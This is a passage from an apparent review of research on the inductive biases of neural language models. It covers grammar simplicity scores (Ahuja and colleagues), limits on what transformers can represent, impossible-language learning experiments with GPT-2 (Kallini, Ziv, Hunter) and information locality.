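Here $n$ is the number of categories, $r_k$ the number of rules for category $k$, $\theta_k$ the probabilities of those rules, and $x_{ki}$ what rule $i$ produces. Each additional category halves the prior. Each additional rule also halves it, and the rule's contents lower it further. The context-free grammar has 25 categories and 38 rules, while the regular grammar has 41 categories and 63 rules. The 16 extra categories divide the regular grammar's prior by $2^{16}$, which lowers its logarithm by about 11. Most of the remaining difference comes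 from the 25 extra rules.

The second term is the likelihood, the probability that the grammar would generate the observed sentence types. Ahuja and colleagues fit the rule probabilities to the data and then multiply the probabilities of all the types.

They also scored two extreme grammars. One lists the training types, and the other, the one-state grammar, lets any kind of word follow any other. Each cell below gives the prior, the likelihood and their sum, in that order. A sum closer to zero is better.

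| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free, subject agreement | −367 − 639 = −1006 | −169 − 34 = −203 |
| Regular, nearest-noun agreement | −619 − 616 = −1235 | −190 − 30 = −220 |
| List of types | −4567 − 574 = −5141 | −281 − 30 = −311 |
| One-state | −58 − 2297 = −2355 | −51 − 121 = −172 |

The list gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, which yields the highest possible log likelihood, 120 × ln(1/120) = −574. But it needs a separate rule for every type, so its prior is very low. The one-state grammar is very short, so its prior is high, but its likelihood is low because it gives nearly all its probability to word sequences that never occur. The regular and context-free grammars fall between these extremes. The regular grammar's log likelihood is 23 higher than the context-free grammar's, but its log prior is 252 lower, so the context-free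 grammar is preferred by 229.

The second column comes from smaller grammars without relative clauses. Each generates 18 types, 12 of them shared. The context-free grammar has almost no advantage in length over the regular grammar because there are so few places to reuse a phrase. It has 15 categories and 21 rules, while the regular grammar has 14 categories and 22 rules. The context-free grammar still does better than the regular grammar, but the one-state grammar does better than both.

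Ahuja and colleagues then trained transformers on 50,000 sentences built from each set of types. The transformers trained on 120 types chose the verb form that agrees with the subject in close to 100% of test sentences, compared with about 50% for those trained on 12 types. With 12 types, they also assigned similar probabilities to sentences from the hierarchical and linear grammars, and varying the number of layers between 2 and 12 did not produce a hierarchical preference. So the transformers generalised hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar had the best score, and showed no preference when neither of the two main grammars did.

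### How much the comparison explains

The evidence that grammar scores match behaviour comes from two datasets, which differ in more than which grammar scores best. Only the larger one contains relative clauses, which Qin and colleagues found make networks more likely to learn the hierarchical rule in the tense task. The same group's experiments with varied syntax trees suggest that a network given very few sentence structures may learn no general rule. Either effect could produce the transformers' results without any comparison of grammars. Ahuja and colleagues describe their finding as a correlation and do not claim that a transformer contains such a grammar.

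The scores also depend on how well the grammars were written. To check this, Ahuja and colleagues ran a search that repeatedly merges two categories whenever this improves the total. On the 120 types, the context-free grammar improved to −984 and the regular one to −1051. The context-free grammar's lead shrank from 229 to 67, so most of its lead had come from redundancy in the handwritten regular grammar. On the 12 types, the merged context-free grammar reached −155 and overtook the one-state grammar, but it now also generated sentences that follow the linear rule. A grammar that allows both kinds of agreement fits the transformers' lack of preference at least as well as the one-state grammar.

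Ahuja and colleagues tried 49 combinations of the prior's penalties for extra categories and rules, and the context-free grammar beat the regular one on the larger dataset every time.

A more consequential choice is to count each sentence type once, however many sentences the network sees. Perfors and colleagues had also done this, which keeps word frequencies out of the comparison. But a transformer's loss covers all 50,000 sentences. If the 120 types were equally common, each would occur about 417 times, and counting every occurrence would multiply the log-likelihoods by 417. The regular grammar's advantage would grow from 23 to about 9,600 and outweigh its worse prior, and the bare list of types would score better than either grammar. Under this prior, the hierarchical grammar therefore best explains which sentence types exist, but not the full training set.

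The comparison also changes two things at once, since one grammar has both reusable phrases and subject agreement and the other has neither. A context-free grammar could reuse phrases and still follow the linear rule by giving each noun phrase the number of its last noun, so that "the zebra by the yaks" counts as plural and takes "swim". It might need a few more rules than a grammar with subject agreement, but there is no reason to expect a gap of 229. Ahuja and colleagues did not score such a grammar, so their figures show that reusable phrases make a grammar shorter, but not that subject agreement does.

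Even if the simplicity argument is right, it describes an ideal learner that compares finished grammars, so it does not explain why transformers take so long to adopt the hierarchical rule or why networks trained from some seeds never do. It fits the finding that a loss on every word favours hierarchy, because a network has to model whole sentences only when trained with such a loss. But nobody has calculated the scores for question formation, the task that most of the debate is about. Ahuja and colleagues left it out because describing pairs of sentences would require a more complex kind of grammar.

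### What a network can represent

Another body of theory concerns which patterns a network can compute at all. A common test case is nested brackets of several types, such as `([{}])`. Each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, much as each verb in a nested sentence must agree with its own subject.

In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers of a fixed size cannot recognise such strings at every length if each attention head attends only to the position it scores highest. Hahn proved a weaker limit for ordinary attention, which averages over many positions. Changing one symbol has less effect as the string gets longer, so the network cannot be both correct and confident on very long strings when a single bracket decides the answer.

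These limits apply to strings of unlimited length. Real sentences are short, and *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that speakers nest phrases only to a limited depth. Theorems that assume a maximum depth are much more favourable. John Hewitt and colleagues proved in 2020 that a recurrent network can generate correctly nested strings with $k$ types of bracket and a depth of at most $m$, using a number of hidden units proportional to $m \log k$. In 2021 Shunyu Yao and colleagues proved that transformers can also handle nesting of limited depth, and described a two-layer transformer that generates such strings.

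A theorem of this kind shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or favour them over other weights that fit the same data. The sentences in the question task have at most one relative clause, so a small network can represent both "move the first auxiliary" and "move the main clause's auxiliary". McCoy and colleagues' GRUs without attention could learn either rule, yet almost always moved the first auxiliary after ambiguous training, so the ability to represent a rule cannot explain the preference.

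The impossibility results don't explain the linear rule either, because they concern limits that appear only as strings grow without bound, and a transformer can move the wrong auxiliary in an eight-word sentence.

Hahn and Mark Rofin came closer to a theory of preference in 2024 by studying which functions transformers find hard to learn. They explained this difficulty by sensitivity, which is how often changing one input symbol changes the output. Parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is an extreme case because changing any symbol reverses the answer. Transformers can represent parity, but Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long inputs, the weights that compute highly sensitive functions are isolated, so small changes to them ruin the result. Training is therefore unlikely to settle on those weights and tends towards functions with low sensitivity.

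This bias does not obviously favour either agreement rule. In "my zebra by the yaks", the linear rule depends only on the number of "yaks" and the hierarchical rule only on the number of "zebra", so both have low sensitivity in this respect. The theorem helps to explain why transformers rarely learn parity, but the earlier account of LSTMs as counters does make a prediction about the two rules, though its effect was only partial.

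### Languages that nobody speaks

Researchers can also study a learner's bias by comparing how easily it learns different languages. In 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that large language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If a language that no human could acquire is as easy for a model to learn as English, the model's biases must differ from ours.

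Kallini and colleagues tested this claim by altering English text and training small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, with five seeds per language. Their languages fall into three groups:

| Group | Language | Change to the English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Random | a new random order for every sentence |
| | Fixed | the same new order for all sentences of one length |
| | Local | a fixed new order within groups of 3, 5 or 10 |
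| Reversed | Partial | everything after a randomly placed marker runs backwards |
| | Full | the whole sentence runs backwards |
| Marked verbs | Control | a number marker directly after the verb: "They clean P his very messy bookshelf" |
| | Counting | the marker comes four words later: "They clean his very messy bookshelf P" |

In the last group, the marker replaces the verb's ending, with S for singular and P for plural. A second counting language places the marker four tokens after the verb, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Linguists generally agree that no human language has a rule of this kind. This language also most resembles the linear rules in this field, since its rule depends only on position.

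Kallini and colleagues measured how well each model predicted new sentences of its own language. The models trained on unaltered English did best. Languages with random shuffling were the hardest to predict, followed by those with fixed shuffling. Languages with local shuffling were easier to predict when the shuffled groups were smaller. The reversed languages were much closer in difficulty to their control, and the counting languages differed only slightly from theirs.

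The result for random shuffling is weak evidence about bias. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, point out that such comparisons must account for how inherently unpredictable each language is. A random order adds information that no learner could predict, so even a perfect model of that language would have a higher loss.

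The overall scores hardly differed between the counting languages and the control, so Kallini and colleagues measured each marker's surprisal, $-\log_2 p(\text{marker} \mid \text{preceding words})$, which is low when the model gives the marker a high probability. Surprisal was lowest in the control language throughout training. The models also learned to predict the markers in the counting languages, but less well, and they did better when the rule counted tokens than when it counted words.

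They also traced how the models choose between S and P. They ran a model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced one internal vector with the corresponding vector from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether the model switched to P. In all three languages, the number information stayed at the subject's position in the early layers and then moved to the last position before the marker. The control model reached nearly 100% on this test after about 1,500 steps, earlier than the others. GPT-2 therefore learned the counting rules with the same mechanism, but more slowly.

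### A preference for nearby words

Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 finds English easier because of information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to stand close together. Someya and colleagues tested this idea with a measure called *m*-local entropy. It is the average uncertainty about the next word for a reader who can see only the $m-1$ words before it:

$$H_m = -\sum_{c} p(c) \sum_{y} p(y \mid c)\,\log p(y \mid c)$$

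The first sum runs over all contexts $c$ of $m-1$ words and the second over all possible next words $y$. The value is low if the nearest words predict the next word well.

They took about 200,000 newspaper sentences and made 123 altered versions by reversing or rearranging the words. Each change is reversible and keeps the length of the sentence, so no information is lost or added, and a perfect learner would predict all versions equally well. Only the local clues change. These are some of the values for $m = 4$, where the reader sees three words:

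| Text | 4-local entropy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.92 |
| Reversed | 2.98 |
| Shuffled within groups of 3 | 3.68 |
| Shuffled within groups of 7 | 4.03 |
| Shuffled across the whole sentence | 4.60 |

Someya and colleagues trained single-layer LSTMs and four-layer transformers on every version. For both architectures, local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in loss between versions.

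This figure comes from one English text and a few kinds of shuffling. Shuffling also breaks up phrases, so the measure cannot separate the loss of nearby clues from the loss of constituents. Someya and colleagues therefore also used languages without English sentence structure, generated by 225 random automata, which move between a few states and emit a symbol at each step. They could calculate the local entropy of these languages exactly. Languages with higher local entropy were again harder to learn, but the relationship was much weaker and varied widely across automata of different sizes. The correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.70 for LSTMs and from 0.29 to 0.86 for transformers, whereas 92% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.96.

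LSTMs and transformers both learn more easily from nearby words, although Someya and colleagues note that their analysis is correlational and does not identify the mechanism. This bias should favour agreement with the nearest noun, whereas a preference for simplicity should favour agreement with the subject. A network might first use nearby words and only later benefit from a more compact description of whole sentences, which would fit the slow change of rule in transformers trained for a long time. Neither study tests this, and Someya and colleagues measured how well networks learn a given language, not which rule they learn when the data allow two.

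### Results from more languages

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the comparison with GPT-2 in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They altered each language in six ways, giving 54 pairs of a real language and an altered one. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 pairs, close to the 27 expected by chance. The differences between real languages were also much larger than those between a language and its altered versions. For instance, Russian and Italian were harder to learn than every altered version of the other seven languages.

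Information locality explains part of this result. GPT-2 favoured the real language in eight of nine cases when the alteration swapped neighbouring words throughout the sentence, which disturbs local clues everywhere. It favoured the real language in only two of nine cases when the alteration reversed the whole sentence or exchanged only its first and third words. Reversal barely changed local entropy in the newspaper text, and exchanging two words leaves most of the sentence intact. The total of 28 also counts tiny and large differences equally.

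The conflict with the English results remains, however. Ziv and colleagues found that GPT-2 learned fully reversed English more easily than the control, while Kallini and colleagues had found the opposite. The two studies used different training text, tokenisation and training settings. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that such choices could change the results, but argue that a real bias should not be so sensitive to them.

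In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) found that their GPT-2 models learned ordinary English better than reversed English, while their LSTMs showed little difference. A third language placed negation according to whether the number of words was odd or even. On the larger of their two datasets, GPT-2 learned this language almost as well as English. But they trained only one model per condition, so these differences could be due to chance.

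Other researchers question what these experiments can establish. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the impossible languages that models learned poorly are simply more complex or random, and that models learned several others almost as easily as English. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that Kallini's ranking of languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary, because linguists have no settled theory of which languages are impossible.

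### Counting and constituents

Hunter (2024) raises the objection most directly relevant to hierarchical rules in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. The marker is next to its verb in the control language but four words away in the counting language. The models could therefore prefer the control because the marker and verb are adjacent, regardless of counting or constituents.

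Both languages also contain the same hierarchical rules. The marker must agree with the subject, and questions work as they do in English. The counting language has an additional rule that moves the marker, and the control has no corresponding rule based on phrases.

Hunter proposes a fairer comparison, in which both languages separate the marker from the verb. One places it four words later, and the other places it at the end of the phrase that follows the verb, usually the object:

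| Four words after the verb | After the object |
|---|---|
| He clean his very messy bookshelf S | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |

The first row is the same in both columns, so it is ambiguous, like the training sentences in the question task. The other two rows distinguish the rules. A learner with a human-like bias should find the right-hand language easier even though the distance between verb and marker varies.

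This comparison requires deciding where each object ends, which is hard to automate and sometimes controversial. The marker is also closer to the verb in many sentences of the right-hand language, so a preference for nearby words could still produce the expected result unless the average distance between marker and verb is similar in the two languages.

Hunter's second proposal keeps the control language and changes the counting rule to count four words from where an auxiliary would stand. In "He without doubt clean it", the marker then goes at the end, while the control language has "He without doubt clean S it". But the control's marker always follows a verb, which makes it easier to predict for a reason unrelated to phrases.

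Hunter makes no prediction about how language models would do on either test. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, accept the pairs as new candidates for the method and leave open which models, if any, would learn the language based on constituents more easily.
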